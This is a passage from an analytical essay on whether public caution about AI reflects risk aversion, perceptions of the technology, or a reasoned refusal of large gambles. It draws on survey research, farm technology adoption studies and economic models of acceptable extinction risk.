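A risk-neutral person likes all three equally, while someone with a γ of 3 wants only the first. People disagree very little about the first technology and a great deal about the last. Risk attitude should therefore matter most among people who think AI could go very well or very badly, and matter little among those who see it as ordinary office software.

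Loss aversion produces a similar pattern. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and is otherwise risk-neutral, would consider the first technology as good as a sure 10% gain, the second as good as no change, and the third as bad as a sure 5% loss. But Chapman and colleagues found that many Americans are not loss averse, so the argument is stronger if it relies on the falling value of extra consumption.

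Political scientists have used the argument to explain why women are warier of AI than men are. In *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues study how differences in risk-taking between men and women affect support for adopting and regulating AI. If women are more risk averse on average and the economic effects of AI are uncertain, women should support it less, and the gap should close when the benefits are certain. The team found that the gap did close in that case, according to Northeastern University (2026). Magistro calls risk "a key part of the puzzle" in Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*.

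Their account has two parts, risk orientation and risk exposure, and only orientation is risk aversion in the sense used here. In the table, orientation determines a person's row and exposure determines their column. A woman with the same γ as a man may still be warier of AI because it threatens her job more than his. If exposure accounted for most of the gap between women and men, it would be wrong to describe that gap as women being more risk averse.

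Jason Jeffrey Jones (2024), a sociologist at Stony Brook University, applies the argument to the American public as a whole in *Support for AI Development*. He reasons that because people often hear AI described as risky, those more willing to take risks should be more willing to see it developed. He therefore includes the general risk question in his daily survey, and he reports that people more willing to take risks do tend to support AI development more, although even the least willing are roughly neutral about it.

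Jones links his result to Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorts people by how early they adopt a new product or practice. The first 2.5% are "innovators", the next 13.5% are "early adopters", and the last 16% are "laggards", with an early majority and a late majority in between. Rogers described innovators as venturesome and argued that people who adopt early cope better with uncertainty and risk.

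However, adopting an innovation is a different decision from supporting its development. A farmer can try a new seed in one field, see how it works for the neighbours and go back to the old seed next year. A person who opposes AI will live with its effects on jobs and politics even if they never use it, and cannot test those effects on a small scale first. Risk aversion might therefore matter more in deciding whether to support AI. Rogers's theory also implies that caution will fade as results come in, but Jason Jeffrey Jones predicts that the link between risk attitude and support will strengthen over the next year, because he thinks people increasingly see AI as risky.

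### Trade, public policy and food

Free trade, like AI, promises a gain on average but threatens some people's jobs. Sean Ehrlich and Cherie Maestas argued in *Risk Orientation, Risk Exposure, and Policy Opinions* (2010) that research on trade opinions had focused on who expects to win or lose and had neglected how people feel about the uncertainty itself. They found that more risk-averse Americans were less favourable to free trade. Borwein and Magistro later applied the two ideas in the paper's title, risk orientation and risk exposure, to AI.

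People can oppose an uncertain policy without being risk averse. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that risk-neutral voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Suppose a reform would give $5 each to 51 of 100 voters and cost the other 49 voters $1 each. Forty-nine of the winners know they will gain. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each expects to lose about 76 cents and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49 although nobody is averse to risk. People could oppose AI for the same reason if they think that its owners and engineers are certain to gain and that everyone else faces poor odds.

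Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Simas avoided this problem in *Risk Orientations and Policy Frames* (2010) by asking people to choose between two policies that would save the same number of lives on average. In their version of a well-known hypothetical, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Respondents who were more accepting of risk in general were more likely to choose the uncertain programme, probably not because they expected it to save more lives on average. This is good evidence that risk attitudes can affect opinions about public policy, at least when the policy is hypothetical and the odds are stated.

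Votes on independence offer evidence from large, real decisions. In 1995 Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. Richard Nadeau, Pierre Martin and André Blais (1999) found that Quebecers' willingness to take risks helped explain their choice, alongside the costs and benefits they expected. In a vote that close, even a weak effect could have decided the outcome. Tània Verge and colleagues have since used risk aversion to explain women's lower support for independence, much as Borwein and Magistro use it for AI.

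Voters in a referendum usually see the status quo as the safe option, but a Quebecer who believed that French would die out inside Canada could have seen staying as the gamble. Similarly, someone with an incurable disease may think the worst outcome is for medical research to continue at its present speed. A risk-averse patient who thinks this might favour faster AI development.

The closest precedent for the question about coin flips is a study of food. In *Risk Perceptions, Risk Preference, and Acceptance of Risky Food*, Lusk and Coble (2005) gave consumers lottery choices unrelated to food. These choices were significantly related to what the consumers said about genetically modified food. Lusk and Coble concluded that risk preferences measured in the laboratory are not artificial, because people seem to use the same preferences in other decisions. They treated the consumers' perceptions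 of the danger as a separate influence, as theory requires. But shoppers who dislike modified food can decline to buy it, so even this result concerns a private choice.

### Farmers and modified seeds

Farmers have more at stake than shoppers, and researchers can check what they planted. In *Time to Change What to Sow*, Liu (2013) studied 320 farmers in four Chinese provinces who had all switched to Bt cotton, which carries a gene that makes it poisonous to the bollworm, China's main cotton pest. The seed cost a farmer five to ten days' wages more at the start but cut total production costs by nearly 28%. Even so, the switch took more than a decade, from the first farmer in the sample in 1993 to the last in 2004.

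In 2006 Liu had the farmers choose between 35 pairs of gambles. One pair, drawn at random, counted for real money, and the average farmer won about a day's wage. The farmers could lose money on some of the gambles, so she could measure loss aversion separately. In any given year, a farmer with a γ of 1 was 31% less likely to switch than a risk-neutral one. A farmer whose loss aversion was one standard deviation above the average was also 12% less likely to switch in a given year.

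These numbers support the view, with some caveats. Liu measured attitudes after everyone had switched, so experience with the seed could have changed their attitudes. In a statistical model that assumes less about how adoption speeds up over time, the effect of risk aversion was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of loss aversion was significant.

A more serious difficulty is that Bt cotton protects against a risk, and risk-averse farmers should be the first to want a seed that makes their income steadier. Drought-tolerant rice also protects against a risk, yet IFPRI's *To take or not to take, risks in technology adoption* (2014) notes that farmers are often slow to adopt seeds of this kind. Liu's model explains why risk-averse farmers might not be the first to want them. The invented figures below, which have the same structure as the model, show what a farmer earns from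 a plot, in yuan, after paying for seed and pesticide.

| | Normal year (80% chance) | Bad year for pests (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Old seed | 150 | 100 |
| Bt seed, if it works | 190 | 190 |
| Bt seed, if it does not work | 140 | 90 |

A farmer who thinks there is only a one-in-six chance that Bt seed works expects to earn 140 yuan on average from either seed. Bt has the wider range of earnings, so a risk-neutral farmer is indifferent and every risk-averse farmer keeps the old seed. A farmer who is sure that Bt works expects it to earn 190 yuan in any year, and it is worth most to the farmers who dislike risk most. Whether risk aversion slows adoption or speeds it up therefore depends on what the farmer believes about the seed.

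In an earlier survey that Liu cites, 70 of 72 Chinese farmers who had not planted Bt cotton in its first year said their main reason was uncertainty about whether it worked. Some may have distrusted the government advisers who recommended it, because the advisers' pay depended on sales of farm supplies. Liu's study therefore found an effect of risk aversion among people who already saw the seed as risky, and she recommends demonstration plots to change that perception. Similarly, risk aversion would lead people to oppose AI only if they also believed that AI adds more risk to their lives than it removes.

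### Ambiguity and loss aversion

Nobody told the cotton farmers the odds that Bt would work, so they may have been avoiding it because the odds were unknown. Liu concedes this and suggests that her measure of risk aversion may be a good proxy for ambiguity aversion. Barham, Chavas and colleagues (2014) measured the two separately in *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*. They offered 191 grain farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin a list of choices between a sure $10 and a gamble on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. In one game the farmers knew that half the chips were red, and in the other they knew nothing about the mix. Farmers who were more cautious when they didn't know the mix counted as ambiguity averse.

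Risk aversion had no clear effect on when these farmers first planted modified corn, but ambiguity aversion made them switch sooner. In any given year, a farmer whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher was about 50% more likely to start planting the corn. For modified soybeans, the increase was 13% and could have been due to chance.

Barham and colleagues explain the difference by what the seeds protect against. Modified corn often resists insects, whose attacks are hard to predict, while modified soybeans resist only weedkiller, and farmers can anticipate weeds. Insect-resistant corn therefore removes some unknown odds from farming. The explanation is plausible, but only 121 farmers answered both games consistently enough to enter the corn analysis, and Barham and colleagues did not ask which kind of modified corn the farmers had planted.

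Studies in poorer countries have had different results. *Risk, ambiguity and the adoption of new technologies* (Ross, Santos and Capon, 2012) found that ambiguity-averse farmers in Laos were slower to take up a new kind of rice and that risk aversion made no difference. John Knight and colleagues found that risk-averse farmers in Ethiopia were less likely to have adopted new inputs and crops, though they measured risk aversion with a single hypothetical question. Jim Engle-Warnick and colleagues measured both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion in Peru, and according to Liu neither predicted whether farmers planted modern varieties.

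| Farmers and technology | Effect of risk aversion | Effect of ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| China, Bt cotton | slower | not measured |
| United States, modified corn | no clear effect | faster |
| United States, modified soybeans | weak sign of faster | no clear effect |
| Laos, non-glutinous rice | no effect | slower |
| Ethiopia, new inputs and crops | slower | not measured |
| Peru, modern varieties | no effect | no effect |

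The farm studies therefore support the view less strongly than Liu's result alone suggests. When researchers measured both attitudes, risk aversion usually had little effect. The odds for AI are at least as uncertain as the odds for a new seed, so a gamble with stated odds may measure the wrong attitude.

Delavande and colleagues found that women were more risk averse than men but less ambiguity averse. If ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, were the main reason people are wary of AI, men should be warier than women, but they are not. This evidence is indirect and comes from a preliminary paper, but it favours risk aversion over ambiguity aversion as an explanation of why women are warier of AI than men.

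Loss aversion is harder to separate from the view, since part of the argument for it is that losses hurt more than equal gains help. Still, risk aversion and loss aversion can have opposite effects. In *Risk preferences and pesticide use by cotton farmers in China*, Liu and Huang (2013) found that risk-averse farmers sprayed more pesticide and loss-averse farmers sprayed less. Spraying protects the harvest but can harm the farmer, so loss-averse farmers may have been thinking of their health. People who are wary of AI may likewise be concerned about a particular loss, such as a job or a skill, which a question about winning money would not detect.

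### Predictions that would separate the views

If caution about AI is ordinary risk aversion, more risk-averse people should support AI less than others who expect the same average benefit from it. The link between risk attitude and support should therefore survive when researchers control for expected benefit. If caution comes from perception instead, the link could disappear under that control, because cautious people might believe that the odds are worse. Such beliefs about genetically modified products were common among the Chinese farmers surveyed in *Risk Amplification, Risk Preference and Acceptance of Transgenic Technology* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which reports that only 37.3% did not amplify the risk.

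Controlling for people's answers to the common survey question of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks would remove part of the effect that the researcher is trying to measure. A risk-averse person will more readily answer "no" even if they agree with everyone else about the odds. It is better to control for how likely people think various outcomes are and how much they think each would help or hurt them personally. Personal effects matter because people may oppose a reform that is good for the average person but bad for their own prospects, as voters did in Fernandez and Rodrik's example.

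On this view, support should also drop when the range of possible outcomes widens but the average stays the same. Researchers could tell one group that AI will raise incomes by 10%, and another that it has an even chance of raising them by 40% or lowering them by 20%. The average is the same, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either. The second group should support AI less, and the difference should be greatest among people who chose a sure sum over a gamble in a separate question. Experiments that only lower the chance of a good outcome can't test this, because they also lower the average benefit, which would reduce support even among risk-neutral people.

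Finally, if the view is right, people's support for AI should change when their risk attitudes do. If a recession or a war made people more cautious, their support should fall afterwards, even if they had learned nothing new about the technology. The best test would be to survey the same people for years. Jason Jeffrey Jones recruits 11 new people a day, so his survey can show only whether the averages move together. In his data, each extra point of willingness to take risks, out of ten, is associated with about 0.2 points more support for AI on a seven-point scale. Average support fell by about half a point between spring 2024 and spring 2026. These figures suggest that for risk attitude alone to account for that fall, the average American's willingness to take risks would have had to drop by more than two and a half points over the same period.

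## The view that caution about AI comes from how the technology is perceived

If caution about AI comes from how people perceive the technology, supporters and opponents differ mainly in what they think AI will do, and their dislike of uncertainty matters much less. Support could then fall by half a point in two years without anyone becoming more risk averse, just because people came to expect worse results from AI.

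### Opposition without risk aversion

Even a risk-neutral person will oppose a technology they expect to do more harm than good. Suppose AI will either raise everyone's income by 40% or lower it by 30%. Carla and Dev each have $100,000 of wealth. Carla is risk neutral and pessimistic, while Dev is risk averse and optimistic.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0 | 3 |
| Chance they give the good outcome | 35% | 80% |
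| Average change in income they expect | −5.5% | +26% |
| Certainty equivalent | −5.5% | +10.7% |
| View of AI | opposes | supports |
| YouGov's offer | flips the coin | takes the $50,000 |

A researcher who took opposition to AI as a sign of risk aversion would misjudge both of them. Carla opposes AI because she expects a loss on average, so a guarantee that everyone would receive the average outcome would not change her mind. It would win over a risk-averse opponent who expected a gain on average.

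Risk attitude matters only over a limited range of beliefs. Carla would support AI if she put the chance of the good outcome above 43%, and Dev would support it above 68%. If both put the chance at 55%, they would disagree only because their values of γ differ. At 30% neither would support it, and at 90% both would. The share of public caution that risk aversion can explain therefore depends on how many people hold beliefs in the middle range.

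### Imposed, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

Research on how people perceive technological dangers began with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared death rates from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with rough estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when someone else imposes them. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so that people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. γ cannot explain a gap between chosen and imposed risks, because under expected utility two activities with the same outcomes and odds are equally good, whoever made the choice. If Starr was right, a person could accept the risks of skiing and still demand much lower risks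 from power stations, with no change in γ.

Starr inferred what people find acceptable from what society already tolerates, but Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of the existing risks too high, which undermines Starr's inference. They saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits, but were willing to accept more risk from the more beneficial activities. They also rated each risk on nine features, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how well science understands it. These ratings were so closely correlated that two dimensions captured most of the differences.

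Paul Slovic, who had worked on that study, described the two dimensions in *Perception of Risk* (1987), using a larger set of 81 hazards. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how they distribute harms and benefits. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths more closely. Members of the League ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth.

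When people call a technology risky, they may mean several things. Some of these fit the expected-utility formula, p × u(good) + (1 − p) × u(bad). The possibility of catastrophe lowers u(bad), and poor scientific understanding makes p harder to judge. But the formula has no term for whether people consented to the risk or whether its burden is fair. Someone who objects to AI because a few companies are imposing it on everyone else isn't expressing a belief about the odds or a dislike of spread in the outcomes.

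Recent evidence suggests that unfamiliarity matters for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals designed to strengthen people's safety 12 percentage points more often than those designed to strengthen innovation. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable, those who expected it to affect them badly, and those who saw it as more of a risk than an opportunity.

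### Why the useful seems safe

People tend to think that beneficial technologies are safe and that dangerous ones are of little use. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this pattern was linked to whether people felt good or bad about the technology overall. Actual risks and benefits don't have to follow the same pattern. If anything, they should go together, because people have little reason to put up with something both dangerous and useless.

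In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether people judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general feeling about it. When people received information about only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, their judgement of its risks tended to change too. The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. These results suggest that many people do derive both judgements from a general feeling. This makes it harder to explain support for AI by perceived risk and perceived benefit, because all three may come from the same feeling.

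Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found the pattern in judgements of AI. They recruited 1,100 adults to represent the German population and gave each person 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about AI in ten years' time, such as "improves our health" and "destroys humanity". People rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they found it overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average scores were +13 for likelihood, +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive overall value.

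Statements that people rated as riskier tended to get lower ratings for benefit, with a correlation of −0.52. When the researchers considered both ratings together, ten more points of perceived benefit went with about seven more points of overall value, and ten more points of perceived risk with about five fewer. In an interview for Dolan (2025), *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner took this to mean that developers and policymakers who want people to accept AI may do better to highlight its benefits than to reduce its risks. He acknowledged that this was controversial, given that some of the dangers are real.

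The lesson does not follow from the data. Perceived risk and benefit accounted for about 96% of the differences in average value ratings between statements, but averaging over some 230 people per statement hides most individual disagreement. More importantly, the same people gave all the ratings within seconds of each other, so anyone who disliked a statement could have marked it as risky, useless and negative. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick reactions instead of careful assessments. If the ratings all reflect one feeling, changing the benefit rating might not change the value rating.

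It is also unclear what people meant by "risk". They rated AI administering justice at +65 for personal risk and AI destroying humanity at only +42. Perhaps they rated extinction as less risky because they thought it unlikely, in which case their risk ratings already include a judgement about probability. Across the statements, likelihood had no significant relation to overall value, but this does not show that people ignore the odds, because they were told to assume that the development had come true when they rated its value.

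The imbalance between risk and benefit found in Germany also appears in the United States. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. When asked how risky AI would be for society, 49% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, compared with 26% when asked how beneficial it would be. When asked about the effects on themselves, 24% chose those points for risk and 25% for benefit. Many people therefore seem to worry about AI for the sake of others, which cannot be measured by asking about their own winnings.

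### What experts see differently

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts and compared their answers with those of the 1,100 Germans. Each pair of scores in the table lists the public's first and the experts' second.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
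|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −5 / 15 | −20 / −4 |
| drives cars independently | 69 / 60 | 36 / −11 | 22 / 55 | 4 / 50 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 / 57 | 49 / 46 | −14 / 13 | −34 / 3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −24 / −33 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public on average, but they rated the destruction of humanity as much worse, and as much less likely. With self-driving cars, the two groups nearly agreed on the likelihood but disagreed about whether the cars would be safe and useful. The experts' mildly positive view of AI destroying many jobs may reflect whose jobs they had in mind, since they saw little risk in AI threatening their own professional future (−13, compared with +15 for the public).

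The experts are a convenience sample. The researchers wrote to about 450 people from their own networks and from lists of recent authors, and most participants worked in Germany. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 were men. Since older Germans in the survey viewed AI more negatively, age could explain part of the gap between experts and the public. But experts probably are more optimistic than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that the Pew Research Center found the same difference when it compared more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, especially in views on medical care, education and the economy.

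Experts' ratings of risk and benefit were also less closely linked than the public's. The correlation between a person's average risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts. This is consistent with people relying on a general feeling when they know little about the details, though experts may have feelings about their own field too.

### Ideology, science and trust

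Political ideology was once a leading explanation for why people perceive AI differently. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reported five online studies of several hundred people each. In one, more socially conservative participants were less comfortable relying on AI to diagnose diseases or drive cars, and saw these uses as riskier. Conservatism was no longer significantly linked to comfort once the analysis accounted for perceived risk. In another, conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in an AI that drives a car, but no more in one that recommends music. Castelo and Ward then tried to persuade conservatives with arguments for medical AI based on purity, tradition and loyalty, but did not succeed.

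Those studies predate ChatGPT, and newer surveys find little sign of a partisan divide. In the American survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 50% of independents rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left–right ideology and support for regulating AI. These findings only partly contradict Castelo and Ward, who also did not find a significant link between conservatism and the perceived risk of AI in general. Their result concerned particular uses with serious consequences, while the newer surveys mostly ask about AI as a whole.

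Beliefs about science predict opinions of AI better than political party does. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or replaces old problems with new ones. They also asked whether respondents agreed with a version of the precautionary principle, that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications. The table shows how much each outcome, on a seven-point scale, changed with a one-point increase in each belief, holding the other beliefs, AI use and demographics constant.

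| One more point of… | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Belief that benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| faith that science solves problems | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| support for precaution | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| support for Silicon Valley's freedom to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 | +0.36 |

Party affiliation had no clear effect on any of the three. Palm and colleagues call the first belief trust in science, but it is closer to optimism about what science does, since someone could trust scientists' honesty and still expect their inventions to cause trouble. The other two questions predict opinions about AI, which is unsurprising because they mention AI. The more informative result is that precaution was related much more strongly to concern than to support. People who want scientists to understand the problems first are more worried, but only slightly less willing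 to see AI developed. Wanting to resolve unknowns before acting also resembles ambiguity aversion, so support for precaution may not depend only on how people perceive the technology.

Eom and colleagues found that 75% of people with a high regard for science supported AI research, compared with 50% of people with a low regard for it. The high-regard group was also twice as likely to expect large benefits for society (37% and 18%), but almost as likely to see large risks (48% and 53%). If a single good or bad feeling about AI produced both judgements, the group that expected much more benefit should have seen much less risk. A high regard for science seems to make people expect more benefit from AI without removing their worries about risk. However, part of the link with benefits is built into the measure of regard for science, which includes confidence that science and technology benefit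 society.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between distrust of technology companies and support for AI regulation. Trust in government was also unrelated to such support, while people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. Trust did seem to affect whom people wanted to write the rules. The preference for government rules over rules made by technology firms was stronger among people with more confidence in their government and weaker among those with more confidence in the firms. The researchers had not planned these last comparisons and call them exploratory. Support for regulation also differs from opposition to AI, since people may want rules because they fear the technology or because they hope to use it safely. Trust could therefore still affect whether people want AI at all.

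Risk aversion and perceptions of AI diverge most clearly by age. Young adults are the most willing to gamble, as YouGov's coin flip showed in Britain, so if wariness of AI were ordinary risk aversion, they should be the least wary. In the American survey they were the most wary. Of those aged 18 to 25, 57% put AI's risk to society in the top two categories, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Only 42% of the young supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 55% of the oldest group. The young may have more to lose, since AI could change their whole careers, but that is a difference in what they expect from AI, not in their taste for risk. In Germany, however, Brauner and colleagues found that older people saw more risk and less benefit, so the American pattern may not hold everywhere.

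### Whether risk attitude shapes perceived danger

Defenders of the risk-aversion view can reply that how dangerous someone thinks AI is depends partly on their risk attitude. Suppose Carla and Dev agree that AI has a 20% chance of cutting their incomes by 30%. Carla is risk neutral, while Dev has a γ of 3, so the loss would be as bad for him as a 52% loss would be for her. If a pollster asks how risky AI is, Dev may well give a higher number, even though he and Carla agree on the chance and size of the loss. The pollster would then mistake a difference in risk attitude for a difference in perception.

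Risk attitude could also change the beliefs themselves. Cautious people may pay more attention to bad news about AI and so come to think harm is more likely. Castelo and Ward made a similar argument, that conservatives see more risk in AI because they are more sensitive to threats in general. Brauner and colleagues asked about willingness to take risks in their German survey because they expected it to affect how dangerous people thought AI was, but they do not report what they found.

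Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz tried to separate perception from attitude in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale* (2002). They asked students about risky activities in several areas of life, such as betting a day's income at the races or riding without a seat belt. For each activity, they measured how likely the person was to do it, how risky they thought it was and how much benefit they expected from it. They then fitted an equation of this form:

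likelihood of doing it = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The perceived-risk rating measures how risky a person thinks an activity is, while the coefficient b measures their attitude to that risk. It gives the change in their willingness to do the activity when it seems one point riskier and the expected benefit stays the same. Someone with a b of zero is indifferent to perceived risk, and someone with a strongly negative b avoids it.

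People who took risks in one area of life often avoided them in another. Women said they were less willing than men to take risks in every area except social life. These differences came mainly from how risky and how rewarding the activities seemed, and much less from differences in b, the weight people gave to perceived risk. Weber and Christopher Hsee had found something similar in 1998, when they asked students in four countries to price financial gambles. The Chinese students were willing to pay the most, mostly because they saw the gambles as less risky, even though everyone was given the same odds and payoffs.

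This method does not fully answer the reply. If Dev gives AI a higher risk rating because losses hurt him more, the equation counts that attitude as perception. The activities in the scale are also ones a person can choose to avoid, unlike the arrival of AI.

Even so, the comparison between experts and the public uses an equation of the same form, with overall value in place of the likelihood of doing something. On the scale from −100 to +100, the equations that Brauner and colleagues fitted are:

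public: value = −3.6 + 0.70 × benefit − 0.36 × risk

experts: value = −10.1 + 0.62 × benefit − 0.20 × risk

Almost the whole gap between the average value the public and the experts place on AI comes from how risky and how useful each group thinks it is. By Weber's measure, the public is nearly twice as averse to perceived risk as the experts are, which supports the risk-aversion view but does not explain the gap. Putting the public's average ratings of benefit and risk (−5.2 and 34.7) into the experts' equation gives a value of −20, the same as the public's actual score. The experts give risk less weight but start from a lower baseline, and at the public's average ratings these differences cancel out. Putting the experts' ratings (15.3 and 19.3) into the public's equation gives a value of about 0, slightly above the experts' own −4. Some of the gap in the ratings could still reflect risk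 attitude, since neither group had to say what chance of harm it had in mind.

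## The view that a risk-averse public should refuse large gambles on AI

People could be right to refuse a large gamble on AI, even at the true odds, if the gains would add little to a comfortable life and the losses could end that life. This holds whatever makes them wary of AI.

### How much danger greater wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. His answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The illustration below simplifies his model to a single event in which AI either permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by ten or kills everyone.

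Comparing these outcomes requires a utility for death, which he sets at zero. With γ above 1, the standard formula gives only negative numbers, which would make any life worse than death, so he adds a constant, ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

The size of ū depends on how much people value their lives. He uses a typical American figure of about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption counts as 1, life today has a utility of 6 at every value of γ. With γ = 2, ū must be 7, because 7 − 1 = 6. Consuming ten times as much raises utility to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9. If δ is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − δ) × 6.9 is more than 6. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is therefore 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

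| γ | Consumption doubles | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Unlimited wealth barely raises the figures in the last two rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. People today have a utility of 6. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and becoming ten times richer takes them to 6.9. With γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3 units, so enough wealth could justify any risk short of certain death.

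In the first of his own models, people decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Their lives become more valuable as they get richer, so at some point they should switch it off. With γ = 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch it on, even with γ = 1, because a 2% chance of losing something worth six times yearly consumption is an expected loss of 12% of yearly consumption, more than the 10% gain. He describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", so how much the answer changes with the assumptions matters more than any particular answer.

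His second model is closer to the illustration because it has a single, immediate risk of extinction. But consumption without AI grows by 2% a year rather than staying constant, which makes the gamble less attractive. Even for unlimited wealth, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3, about half and a third of the illustration's figures, respectively.

These limits are for an average American, and people who consume less should accept more risk. In the tenfold illustration with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a 26% chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6%. A single decision about AI would therefore be too cautious for some people and too risky for others, even if they all had the same γ and agreed about the odds.

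### Longer lives and safer AI

The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction in the second model if yearly mortality stays at 1% and if AI cuts it to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | Unlimited wealth, longer lives |
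|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, the future counts for 1% less each year because of impatience (net of births) and another 1% less because people die. Halving mortality cuts this yearly discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, at any value of γ. A risk-averse person who would reject a 5% risk for more wealth might therefore accept a much larger one for better health.

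Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the risk people should accept if AI brings only wealth, because they have more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, it raises the acceptable risk, to above 90% in one of his examples. This is partly because fewer people die while births continue at the same rate, so the population grows. When he instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of each life, the acceptable risk is 50%.

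The model leaves out two things that would make people more cautious. It includes only two options, using AI and refusing it, but society might do better to wait while researchers make AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left.

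In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles I. Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones estimates that if the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, this valuation could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Someone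 who accepts these estimates should want a great deal of safety work before taking the gamble, but need not reject AI altogether.

### Choosing for other people

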